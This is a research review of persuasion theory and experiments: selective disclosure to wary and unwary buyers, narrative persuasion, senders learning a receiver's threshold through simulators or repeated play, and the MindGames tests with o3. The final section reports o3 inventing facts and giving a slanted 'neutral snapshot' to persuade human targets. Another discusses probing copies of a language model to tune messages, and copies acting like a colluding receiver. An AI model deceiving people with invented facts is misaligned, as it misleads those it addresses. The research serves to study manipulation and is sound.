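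Suppose each of the two attributes is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and an informed seller shows the better one, worth 0.8. An unwary buyer assumes the other is worth 0.5, the average, and estimates the total at 1.3. A wary buyer realises the other must be worth less than 0.8, so 0.4 on average, and estimates 1.2. If the buyer's best alternative is worth 1, an uninformed seller makes a sale half the time and the buyer gains 0.125 on average. An informed seller sells to a wary buyer 56% of the time, and the buyer gains 0.148 on average. It sells to an unwary buyer 75% of the time, and the buyer gains 0.125 on average. The unwary buyer makes more bad purchases than with an uninformed seller but misses fewer good ones, and with these values the two effects cancel exactly.

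Wary buyers gain from the seller's knowledge under most standard distributions, including the uniform, the normal and the exponential. They learn the value of one attribute and an upper limit on the other. The exceptions that Hoffmann and colleagues construct have an unusually thick tail of very bad values, so a buyer would rather see the worse attribute. As in the phone example, unwary buyers facing a single seller gain when their alternative is better than the average product and lose when it is worse, provided the distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

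A seller may also be able to say nothing. In a variant of the model, the seller learns the buyer's value for the product only with some probability, and then decides whether to reveal it. Suppose the value is uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller learns it a quarter of the time, a wary buyer estimates the average value at 0.46 after silence. If the seller learns it three-quarters of the time, the estimate should fall to 0.33. A buyer that thinks the seller learns the value a quarter of the time, when it is really three-quarters, reasons correctly from that mistaken belief and still estimates 0.46, although the correct figure is then 0.34.

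### When privacy rules help

If buyers can't observe whether a seller has looked at their data, the seller always does better by looking, whatever the buyers believe, so wary buyers assume it has. In the phone example, this leaves the seller with sales of 50%, when it could have had 75% by proving it hadn't looked. A law requiring the buyer's consent lets the seller prove this, because a seller that never asks can't have looked. So the seller doesn't ask, and the wary buyer's surplus falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Hoffmann and colleagues find that consent rules can backfire in this way when prices are the same for everyone, buyers are wary and competition is weak. With enough similar sellers, each prefers to look even if buyers know about it, because a buyer with many alternatives will only choose a product that looks excellent.

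In the phone example, a consent rule does not harm an unwary buyer and may help. If a request for consent alerts the buyer, the buyer gets 0.3, and if the seller never asks, the buyer gets 0.2. Both are better than the 0.1 the buyer would otherwise get. Unwary buyers can also protect wary ones. If the seller must decide openly whether to collect data on all its customers, it will collect the data when more than half of them are unwary, and the wary ones then get 0.3.

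Competition can protect unwary buyers in place of a privacy rule. If several similar sellers all have a buyer's data, an unwary buyer overrates all their products in the same way, and so still ranks them correctly and chooses as a wary buyer would. This protection can fail when only one seller has the data.

The results change when sellers personalise prices. A single seller that can see how much a buyer expects to gain will charge that full amount. Wary buyers then gain nothing from the seller's knowledge, and unwary buyers pay more than the product is worth and would do better to stay out of the market. With two sellers, the better one can charge the difference that the buyer perceives between the two products. If the sellers show attributes worth 0.9 and 0.6, an unwary buyer pays the difference of 0.3. A wary buyer pays 0.45, because they infer that the first product's hidden attribute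 is probably better too. If attribute values are uniformly distributed, a wary buyer's average payoff falls from 0.83 to 0.80 when both sellers have the data, while an unwary buyer's rises to 0.93. With many sellers, close rivals keep prices down and wary buyers gain too. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that when similar firms personalise their prices, a ban on collecting the data helps consumers only if competition is too weak.

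### Fitting a story to the receiver's data

A sender that can see which data the receiver has can also offer an explanation of them. Suppose the receiver's notes record that three of the last ten backups failed. A sender that has read the notes can write that all three failures came from a disk that is no longer in service, but without reading them it wouldn't know that the failures needed explaining.

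In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), the sender and receiver see the same data, and the sender proposes a way of interpreting it, called a model or narrative. The receiver adopts this model if it explains the data better than their own does, without asking why the sender chose it. The sender faces a trade-off, because models that fit the data better move the receiver's beliefs less.

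The limit follows from Bayes's rule. The receivers in the last section initially believe a proposal is good with probability 0.3. A story's *fit* is the probability it gives to the data. If a story raises the receiver's belief to t, then t times the fit is the probability that the proposal is good and the data turn out this way, which can't exceed 0.3. The fit is therefore at most 0.3/t, or 0.4 for a strict receiver with a threshold of 0.75. A committed sender could persuade a strict receiver with the same probability, 0.4. A sender with a story can do it every time if it sees the data and the receiver's own explanation gives the data a probability of 0.4 or less.

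Long, noisy records easily meet this condition. Even the correct explanation of ten coin tosses gives the exact sequence a probability of about one in a thousand. In the 2019 working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that when there is a lot of random data, a wrong story often beats the true one because it fits the data better. Competing persuaders tend to push each other towards stories that fit the data so well that they don't change beliefs much. A persuader with several receivers does better by sending each a tailored private message.

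Such a receiver may still benefit from listening. In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect on the receiver into two parts: the gain from replacing its own story with the true one, and the change from then replacing the true story with the sender's. The second part can't be positive, because acting on a false story is never better on average than acting on the true one. But the first can be large enough to outweigh it, much as a slanted message about the database could still be more useful than a brochure.

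### A sender that can't see the data

*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a sender who does not see the data. The sender can offer several stories in advance, and the receiver will adopt whichever fits the data best once they arrive.

In Aina's main example, voters hear two stories before an election. According to the official story, the reported result is right 99% of the time. According to a conspiracy theory, a win for a certain politician would almost always be reported as a loss, and a loss would be reported as a win or a loss at random. A voter who gives the politician a 70% chance of winning fairly adopts the official story after a reported win and becomes almost certain that the politician won. A reported loss has a probability of 30% under the official story and 84% under the conspiracy theory, so after a reported loss the voter adopts the conspiracy theory and is 82% sure that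 the politician really won. With the same two stories, a voter who starts at 30% rejects the politician whatever the report. The sender needed to know what the voter already believed, but not which result would be reported.

Offering stories in advance has limits, because each story must beat the others on the data it is meant for. Each possible set of data has a highest fit that a story producing the desired belief could reach. Under Aina's condition, these figures must add up to at least 1 for the sender to persuade the receiver in every case. For a strict receiver, each figure is 0.4. With two possible sets of data, the total is only 0.8, so the sender can't persuade the receiver in both cases. With three, the total is 1.2 and the sender can always succeed, so more varied data give the sender more freedom.

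Aina also works out what seeing the data would be worth to a financial adviser who earns a commission on one investment. Investors who start out 70% confident in it put in all their money whatever their past experience. The adviser only has to tell them both that early success predicts later success and that what goes down comes back up. Seeing their experience is worth nothing to the adviser. Investors who start at 30% are harder to persuade, and the best pair of stories gets them to invest 74% of their money on average. An adviser who knew each investor's experience could get all of it, a gain of 26 percentage points. (The paper gives the gap as 74%, but by its own figures that is the share invested.)

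These results assume that the receiver has no explanation of its own. Aina shows that if it has one, a sender that offers stories in advance, without seeing the data, can achieve the same outcome as a sender that sees the data. The receiver's own explanation restricts the sender more than competition between the stories does. Hiding the data from the sender would then not protect the receiver, at least if the sender knows how the receiver thinks and can send it contradictory stories without arousing suspicion.

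### An experiment with advisers and investors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas on people recruited online. Investors saw ten years of results for an invented company, each year a success or a failure, and had to estimate its current chance of success. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that the chance of success was constant before the change and constant after it. An adviser sent each investor three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it and the chance after it. A third of advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

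In one treatment, the advisers knew the true numbers. In another, they knew only the ten results, and the investors were aware of this. Each treatment had 360 participants. In both, investors' estimates moved in the direction that paid the adviser. Standard cheap-talk theory predicts no influence in the second treatment, because the adviser had no information to pass on. Some reliance on advice may still have been sensible, because a third of the advisers were trying to help and might have read the data more carefully.

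Advisers fitted their stories to the data. Those who wanted a high estimate tended to claim a high current chance of success and a low earlier one, which made the claim look consistent with the record. In another treatment, investors chose between messages from a human adviser and a computerised one, without knowing which was which. When the computer sent the exact truth, investors still chose the human's message 49% of the time. In other rounds, the computer's claim about the current chance stayed fixed while its supporting numbers varied. Investors chose the human's message 7.8 percentage points less often when those numbers fitted the data well than when they were random. Human advisers who saw a well-fitting rival story made their own fit better and exaggerated less, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts.

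Barron and Fries then tested ways to protect investors, using the advisers who knew the truth as the comparison. When advisers had a reason to mislead, investors' estimates were off by 15.3 percentage points on average. Hiding the ten results from the adviser changed this error by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.75, so a reduction of more than about a tenth of the error is unlikely. This is close to a direct test of what seeing the receiver's data adds. But these advisers still knew the true chances of success and the year of the change, so they could guess roughly what the results looked like. Hiding the results might have had more effect on advisers without that knowledge. Asking investors to form their own estimate before reading the message didn't help either.

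### How people discount interested senders

The third protection was to tell investors what their adviser stood to gain. They became more sceptical, and the gap between the estimates of investors whose advisers wanted high figures and those whose advisers wanted low ones shrank considerably. But their average error fell by only 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 30% of the messages from advisers with a conflict of interest were true, and investors distrusted those too. Compared with investors who didn't know the incentives, their error was about 1.6 points smaller when the adviser had lied and 2.4 points larger when the adviser had told the truth. The 2.4-point increase isn't significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes is.

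Readers also discount research when they know about a conflict of interest. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, estimate from surveys that readers value a paper 39% less if it has one. This general discount differs from what a wary receiver does. The wary buyer of the phone believes everything the seller shows, because the seller can't lie, and lowers only the estimate of the attribute that the seller left out. A buyer who instead discounted the good news about the battery might turn down a phone worth having.

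In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, a follow-up experiment registered for spring 2025, the investor sees an on-screen warning that highlights whether the adviser has a conflict of interest and reminds the investor that the adviser has no additional information.

### What a receiver needs to know to be wary

The phone buyer will be wary only if they suspect that the seller knows which attribute matters. If the buyer puts the chance of this at q, seeing the irrelevant attribute lowers their estimate of the chance that the relevant one is good from 1/2 to (1 − q)/2. At a price of 0.4, the buyer stops buying once q exceeds 0.2, so a fairly mild suspicion is enough. A buyer who never considers this possibility will buy every time.

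The buyer must also know what the sender wants. A competitor who wanted to prevent the sale would show the important attribute only when it was bad, so a buyer shown the irrelevant attribute could infer that the important one was good. Suppose the buyer knows that the sender has seen the buyer's preferences, but thinks the sender is equally likely to be the seller or the competitor. Then the buyer learns nothing about the important attribute from being shown the irrelevant one, and the buyer's surplus is 0.2, the same as with a sender that picks an attribute at random.

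Even a receiver that knows both things can only draw conclusions from omissions it notices. In the database case, the sender reported that backups had restored the lost records. A wary receiver could have wondered why a sender that wanted the migration approved didn't mention how long the recovery took. It would have found it harder to suspect a rise in the licence fee, because nothing in the message or the receiver's notes suggested that the fee might change.

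## Game theory: whether a sender can learn a context it is not shown

Hiding the receiver's context protects the receiver only if the sender can't learn what it needs another way. A sender may be able to test messages on a model of the receiver before writing to the real one, or it may deal with the same receiver many times and learn from its choices. Most of the theory assumes a committed sender, as in Bayesian persuasion.

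### Trying messages on a simulator

*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender that can query a simulator of the receiver a limited number of times before committing to a disclosure rule. The simulator might be a focus group, a test on a few users or a machine learning model. In each query, the sender specifies a disclosure rule and one of that rule's messages, and the simulator returns the yes-or-no choice the receiver would make after reading the message.

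Harris and colleagues assume that receivers differ only in how readily they say yes, so any message that persuades a reluctant receiver also persuades a more willing one. Each query therefore splits the possible receivers into a more willing group and a more reluctant one, and K queries can sort them into at most 2^K groups.

Suppose, as before, that a proposal is good with probability 0.3, and that the receiver's threshold is equally likely to be 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and so on up to 0.75. The sender first asks whether the receiver would accept the proposal after a message that raised its belief to 0.55. If the answer is yes, the threshold is one of the four lowest; otherwise it is one of the four highest. After a no, the sender asks about 0.65, and if the answer is yes, it asks about 0.60. If the answer to that is no, the threshold is 0.65. Three queries are always enough to find the exact threshold.

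| Queries | Sender's success rate | Receiver's average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0 |

One well-chosen query gives the sender more than half of what it can gain, and the receiver loses about half its surplus. The best first query depends on how many will follow. If the sender has only one query, it should ask about 0.50, which separates the three lowest thresholds from the other five. If it has three, it should start with 0.55, because asking about 0.50 could leave five thresholds, which two more queries can't tell apart.

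Harris and colleagues' method allows for this by choosing all the dividing points together. It first works out how well the sender could do against each run of neighbouring types, then builds the best overall division from the best smaller ones. With K queries to come, there can be up to 2^K − 1 dividing points, or seven in the example. The sender tests the middle point first and halves the remaining range with each query, so it needs to test only K points.

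A lenient receiver can claim to be strict when the sender asks it directly, but not when the sender asks a simulator, because the receiver doesn't choose the simulator's answers. Knowing about the queries and being wary doesn't help the receiver either. It would draw the same conclusion from a message without knowing about them, because the sender learns only about the receiver from the queries, not about the proposal, and the receiver already knows the disclosure rule.

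Harris and colleagues show that the sender's success rate falls smoothly as the simulator gets less accurate, provided the sender treats the receiver as slightly more reluctant than the simulated threshold implies. In the example, if the simulated threshold is 0.50 but may be one step too low, the sender can aim for 0.55. This lowers its success rate from 60% to 55% but removes the risk of failing completely. A receiver whose threshold is 0.50 then keeps a surplus of about 0.03.

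Penalizing the sender for each query also helps the receiver. If a yes is worth 1 to the sender and the penalty is 0.06 per query, the sender does best to ask once and stop. When some queries carry larger penalties than others, the sender may do better to start with a low-penalty query that divides the receivers unevenly.

### Learning from the receiver's choices

A sender without a simulator can experiment on real receivers. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) considers a sender that knows what its receivers want but not their prior. The sender guesses a prior and sends a message that would leave a receiver with that prior indifferent between actions. The receiver's choice then shows whether the true prior is above or below the guess. The sender's regret is its total shortfall over T rounds compared with a sender that knew the prior from the start. With two actions,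 regret grows no faster than log log T, which is about 2.6 for a million rounds.

Learning about a whole source of information takes longer. In Vurankaya and Topcu's model, the receiver combines the sender's message with a private signal, such as a review. The sender knows the prior, both sides' payoffs and how many different signals the receiver's source can send, but not what the signals mean. In each round, the sender commits to a messaging rule, observes the true state, sends a message and sees only what the receiver does.

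The earlier example shows how this can be enough. The receiver acts if it believes the proposal is good with probability at least 0.5, and it reads a review that is right two times in three. Suppose the sender tries messages of different strengths, measured by the belief each would produce in someone who hadn't read the review. If that belief is below 1/3, the receiver never acts. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it acts only after a favourable review, which happens two-thirds of the time when the proposal is good and one-third of the time when it is bad. Above 2/3, it always acts. The sender sees two jumps in behaviour and can work out from them how reliable the reviews are without reading any. The positions of the jumps show how strong its message must be after each kind of review, and their sizes show how often each kind appears when the proposal is good and when it is bad.

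With more than two states, there can be exponentially many regions of belief to explore. Vurankaya and Topcu avoid exploring them all by searching along a single line through the space of beliefs. One end is a random belief spread over the states in which the receiver should say no, and the other is a random belief spread over those in which it should say yes. They trim both ends because some states would come up too rarely there to measure anything. From the no end to the yes end, the receiver's probability of saying yes rises in jumps, with at most one per private signal. Because the ends are random, two jumps are unlikely to be very close together.

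The sender measures behaviour at one point on the line by repeating a rule that produces that belief as often as possible and counting the yeses in each state. It starts with the two ends and the midpoint, then keeps halving any stretch where behaviour differs between the ends until it has isolated each jump. The size of each jump gives the probability of the corresponding private signal in each state. The sender then tests beliefs away from the line to find the rest of the boundary at which that signal changes the receiver's choice. Finally, it computes the best rule for the source it has inferred, leaving a margin for error near the boundaries, and uses that rule for the remaining rounds.

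Vurankaya and Topcu prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The bound also includes a problem-dependent factor, which is about 7.6 in the review example. Even without the logarithmic factors and a further numerical constant, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 3,400 rounds, and it takes about 34 million rounds to guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1. A sender may learn much faster than this in practice, and it is an open question whether a better algorithm could improve on T^(3/4).

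The sender learns how the source works, but not what a particular review said. In the example, a sender that doesn't know about the reviews aims for a belief of 0.5 and succeeds 30% of the time. Learning how reliable they are raises its success rate to 45%. This also helps the receiver, whose surplus rises from 0.05 to 0.075 because the sender has to provide stronger evidence. Only a sender that sees the reviews can take that surplus away. Hiding the context therefore only delays a sender from learning the receiver's lasting habits, but it can keep the receiver's current information private permanently.

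### When learning fails

The algorithm assumes that the source never changes. If the reviews in the example started being right three times in four after the sender had settled on its rule, an unfavourable review would outweigh the sender's message. The sender's success rate would fall from 45% to 26%, and it would have to start learning again.

Learning can be harder when the receiver's payoffs change. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, a class that includes Bayesian persuasion. The follower's payoffs are drawn at random each round, and the leader doesn't know what the possible payoffs are. If the leader sees only the follower's actions, then in some games with 32-bit payoffs, any learning method does badly for around 2^64 rounds.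 Only a tiny set of strategies works in these games, and the responses to all the others look the same. But *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a leader that knows the possible payoffs in advance can learn from actions alone, with regret of about √T over T rounds. The negative result doesn't apply to Vurankaya and Topcu's sender because it observes the true state, which is correlated with the private signal.

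Having more than two actions can also protect the receiver. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sender that doesn't know the receiver's payoffs may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, even if it knows the prior. This is because the best rule may rely on an action that the receiver takes at only one of exponentially many candidate beliefs. With a simulator, however, extra actions can make each answer more informative, and Harris and colleagues give an example with d states and d actions in which one query distinguishes d types of receiver.

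So far the receiver has responded honestly in every round. A receiver that expects to meet the sender again might refuse a good offer to seem strict. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers that deceive in this way, by imitating another type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) gives an example in which the follower's gain from deception can be arbitrarily large.

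In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.75, a lenient receiver that refuses at a belief of 0.6 loses 0.2 once. If the sender then treats it as strict, the receiver gains 0.14 in every later round. If the receiver values each round 10% less than the one before, these later gains are worth 1.26 in total, which is more than the 0.2 it loses, so it refuses.

The sender can remove the receiver's incentive to bluff by waiting. In *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025), the sender records one response, ignores the receiver's choices for a fixed number of rounds, and only then updates its rule. In the threshold example, a delay of 18 rounds reduces the value of the later gains to below 0.2, so bluffing no longer benefits the receiver. Li and Lin prove that with such delays, regret grows only like the square of log T.

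If the receiver cares about the future as much as the present, no delay is long enough to guarantee that the sender avoids losses. Li and Lin construct a case in which the sender loses at least 1/16 per round on average, however long the interaction lasts and whatever learning method it uses. Their proof shows that learning from such a receiver is equivalent to letting it choose from a menu of disclosure rules, which is much like asking it for its type.

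This protection may not extend to other kinds of interaction. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar result about prices, where a seller gains nothing by learning about a patient buyer who buys strategically. It then shows that in randomly generated leader-follower games with many types of follower, the leader can nearly always benefit from learning, even when the follower is fully patient.

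### Copies of one language model

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that AI agents may be able to simulate each other if they have access to each other's source code. A sender that can run the receiver's model can easily try thousands of messages on it without the receiver knowing, or use the answers to train a separate predictor of the receiver's attitudes. The model also stays the same until its developer updates it, and in many tasks its answer is effectively an approval or a rejection.

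Copies of a model are also unlikely to bluff, because a copy with no memory between conversations gains nothing later by refusing a good offer now. But other copies might benefit if the refusal led the sender to conclude that the model was strict. Copies that acted for one another's benefit could therefore behave like Li and Lin's patient receiver.

The simulator doesn't have to be an exact copy of the receiver. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models play the court in historical London trials. Large models revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes's rule requires, while small ones were noisier. The researchers then trained small models to persuade simulated courts. Training on courts with a variety of biases, rather than only Bayesian ones, increased the average change in the court's belief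 by 2.5% to 12%, even when the court was a different model, GPT-5-mini. This suggests that practice on simulated receivers can carry over to others, although the experiment didn't test what a sender gains from knowing a particular receiver's context.

A copy of the model lacks that context. In the database case, a copy without the receiver's notes might approve the migration at a belief of 0.50, while the real receiver, instructed to put safety first, requires 0.75. A sender that trusted the copy would expect to succeed 60% of the time but would never succeed. The sender could instead run the copy with many plausible sets of notes to learn how thresholds vary, but this would not reveal its own receiver's threshold. In the example with eight thresholds, the sender already knew how they varied, yet without queries about its own receiver it succeeded only 40% of the time.

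## Experiments that reveal or hide the receiver's mental state

Senders in game theory work out their best message from whatever they know, but a language model may not. It could ignore information about a receiver's values, or persuade the receiver just as well without it. Moore and colleagues tested this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Some games revealed to o3 what the other player knew and wanted, and others hid it. Human persuaders played the same game for comparison.

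### What question-and-answer tests miss

Most theory-of-mind tests consist of questions about a story. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. A model can get this right by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing what Sally believes. Its training data may also have included many versions of the story. The test also doesn't require the test-taker to decide what to tell Sally, as a sender must.

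Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to that agent's behaviour. Many of the open models they tested predicted well but struggled to adapt, even when their partner followed a very simple rule. *SimpleToM* (2024) found the same kind of gap that Saxena and colleagues later measured in Llama-3.1-8B. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

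Players can also pass some interactive tests without thinking about what the other player knows. In Rocca and colleagues' word-matching game, two players who know each other's professions can succeed by picking the word that fits both. The weaker models relied more on this kind of shortcut.

Slater and colleagues gave models 440 tasks that involved producing a false belief in a character, and paired each task with questions about a story in which the same belief came about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions correctly but failed to produce the belief in 172 cases, and it produced the belief but answered incorrectly in only 26. For GPT-5, the figures were 62 and 74. GPT-5 produced the belief in 73% of the cases where it had answered incorrectly, compared with 80% overall, so its answers were a poor guide to whether it could produce the belief.

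### A game that full disclosure loses

In Moore and colleagues' game, MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a topic such as AI policy or a school's lunch menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. A proposal gains a point for each change the target would welcome and loses a point for each one it would dislike. Facts the target doesn't know count as zero.

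The persuader knows all nine facts, but the target lacks four of them. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal. A computer program selects the payoffs so that the target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and would prefer a different unwanted proposal if it learned everything. The target will choose the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular missing facts and not the other two.

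In one game about AI policy, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. Asterisks in the table mark the four facts the target lacks. Those four come from Moore and colleagues' example, and the other five are filled in for illustration.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
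| A | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. If the persuader says that A would speed up development, A ties with C, but a target that follows the rules strictly keeps its initial choice. If the persuader adds that C would reduce safety, the target switches to A. The persuader should stop there, because a target that also learned both facts about B would choose B.

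The target gains from being persuaded in this game, since A is worth 1 to it and C is worth nothing. But it would have gained twice as much if the persuader had told it everything. If the target follows the scoring rule, the persuader can win only by disclosing information selectively, and the target doesn't get its best choice when the persuader wins.

A persuader that picks facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games, which it achieves by picking six facts, possibly repeating some. With six picks, it avoids both harmful facts 22% of the time, and in 34% of those cases it includes both useful ones.

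The persuader can win with a single message in the *revealed* condition, but in the *hidden* condition it has to ask questions first or rely on luck.

### A target that responds only to facts

In the first experiment, the target was a program that follows the scoring rule exactly. It answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and ignores any argument that doesn't contain one of the nine facts. It also draws no conclusions from what the persuader leaves out. Because its answers are truthful, a persuader that asks the right questions can learn everything that the revealed condition would have shown it.

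o3 persuaded the bot in 6% of hidden games and 65% of revealed ones. Human persuaders succeeded in 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, a difference that isn't statistically significant. There were about 200 games of each kind. Seeing the target's mental state was therefore worth 59 percentage points to o3 and nothing measurable to people. Without it, o3 did no better than a persuader that picks facts at random.

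The 59 points partly reflect how poorly o3 sought information that the bot would have provided. In hidden games, o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts on average, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. In one transcript, o3 opened by praising its proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't check whether the target wanted those things until its fourth message, and the target disliked both. A person who won a hidden game began by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked, then used two messages to compare the two proposals that mattered.

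An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had the same trouble. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind*, which introduced the game and supplied the human results above, it won 78% of revealed games, but its success rate in hidden games was 11 points lower than people's. Its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

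The same study then changed the hidden game in several ways, with 20 games for each version. When o1-preview was given an example of a successful game, it won 60% of the time, up from about 20%. When it had to choose on every turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80%, about as often as when it could see everything. Instructions hinting that it could ask about preferences didn't help. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only when it had to choose between asking and disclosing. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in every version but won no more often, so they apparently couldn't use the answers.

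Twenty games is a small sample, but a jump from about 20% to 80% is too large to be luck. It suggests that o1-preview could plan well enough once it had the information, and that its main weakness was not thinking to ask. According to the study, knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind. That may be right as psychology, but a model's failure to ask offers receivers little protection, because anyone who builds a persuader can add a step that makes it ask.

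As in MindGames, language models rarely asked questions in a bargaining study, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025). Listening and probing made up under 5% of the strategies they used, compared with 30% of those people used.

### People in place of the bot

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. Moore and colleagues assigned values to each target and paid a dollar whenever the target chose the best proposal for those values. In the third, targets acted on their own values, and persuaders in the revealed condition saw their target's answers to a short survey. Persuaders earned a dollar for each success. The table lists the hidden result before the revealed result.

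| Target | Persuader | Success | Questions asked per game | Facts disclosed per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6%, 65% | 4.7, 3.3 | 5.3, 4.0 |
| Rational bot | People | 29%, 22% | 6.1, 3.4 | 2.5, 2.4 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51%, 66% | 0.4, 2.2 | 4.4, 3.7 |
| People with assigned values | People | 34%, 35% | 1.6, 1.4 | 1.9, 1.7 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43%, 94% | 0.6, 1.1 | 5.1, 4.9 |
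| People with their own values | People | 37%, 54% | 1.3, 1.3 | 2.6, 1.8 |

With assigned values, o3 persuaded about half of its targets without seeing their mental states, and it rarely asked about them. Seeing them raised that rate by 15 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. But only 43 games with hidden mental states and 35 with revealed ones counted, too few to rule out a large benefit. A simple calculation, which ignores that some people played several games, puts the true difference between a loss of 7 points and a gain of 36.

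When people played with their own values, o3's success rate more than doubled, from 10 of 23 games when their survey answers were hidden to 17 of 18 when it could see them. These samples are small, and other researchers have run much larger trials of personalised messages. Human persuaders also did better when they could see the answers, by 17 points, but that difference isn't significant.

The numbers are small because Moore and colleagues kept only the games in which the target's first choice matched its values, as the bot's would have. This removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and 78% of o3's revealed games in the third. Targets made their first choice before reading any messages, so a persuader couldn't influence which games counted. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, however, the effect of seeing the survey answers on o3's odds of success fell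 from a factor of 22 to a factor of 1.8 and was no longer significant.

There is reason to expect a figure somewhat below 94%. Some of the people who failed the check may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, so o3 didn't need to persuade them. For others, the survey answers didn't reliably predict what they would choose, so o3 had a misleading profile. The 94% therefore applies, at best, to people whose profile is accurate. A profile that a company pieces together from someone's browsing may be much less accurate than one based on a survey.

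o3's lead over human persuaders is sturdier. In revealed games it beat them by 31 points with assigned values and by 40 points with people's own values, and both differences are significant under either rule, although the second falls just short under the strict rule after a correction for testing several hypotheses. That lead compares two persuaders with the same information, so it can't show how much the information was worth.

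### How o3 persuaded people

Moore and colleagues also worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the facts disclosed to each human target. With assigned values, o3's facts would have moved the bot in 2% of hidden games and 17% of revealed ones. For human persuaders, the figures were 2% and 0%. With people's own values, and hidden and revealed games combined, o3 persuaded 66% of targets, but its facts would have moved the bot in only 12% of games. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%. Most of the persuasion therefore worked by means the bot would have ignored.

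Moore and colleagues conclude from this that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They suggest that o3 has learned which arguments tend to go with success, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour and plan how to change those beliefs and desires. People planned this way with the bot, which left them no alternative, but rarely with other people. Moore and colleagues predict that human persuaders would do better than o3 with targets who think hard about what they read, but they haven't tested this.

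They acknowledge that their results have other possible explanations. o3 may have failed against the bot because it plans poorly over many steps or loses track of who knows what. It may also be accustomed to cooperative partners. People tend to volunteer what they know and want, and the human targets told o3 at least as much as the bot had, although o3 asked them far fewer questions. So less was hidden from o3 in the hidden condition when the target was a person. What people volunteered can't be the whole explanation, because a persuader that used it to pick the right facts would have persuaded the bot too.

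Ties probably account for some of the gap. In the AI policy game, one fact about proposal A is enough to make it look as good as C. The bot sticks with C, but a person might go along with the persuader, since A looks no worse. With assigned values, people chose what the bot would have in 61% of games and an option that looked equally good in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, they chose something better for themselves, judged by all nine facts. They almost never chose something worse.

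So giving way to the persuader often left targets better off than the bot's choice would have. But the bot's choice is a weak baseline, and a sender that told targets everything would have been a fairer comparison. Targets played 2.7 games on average and earned an average bonus of only 9 cents, which suggests that few found the proposal that was best for them. The comparison with the bot also combines games with human and AI persuaders, so it can't show whether people did worse when o3 could see their values.

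Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 persuaded people by flooding them with information, but their own analysis gives this idea little support. The model's messages were about three times as long as those of human persuaders and contained more facts. In the second experiment, however, longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for who wrote them, and the number of different facts made no clear difference.

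More troublingly, the transcripts show o3 inventing facts. The game specifies only whether an attribute rises, falls or stays the same, but o3 told one target that a wider menu would lead to 15–20% food waste, another that school dietitians had helped to draft its plan, and a third that turbines would raise local biodiversity by at least 20%. When someone asked for a neutral view of some ocean energy proposals, o3 gave a "neutral snapshot" full of invented details that favoured its own proposal. These examples come from both hidden and revealed games, so o3 didn't need to see a target's values to deceive the target. Moore and colleagues don't report how often o3 invented details.

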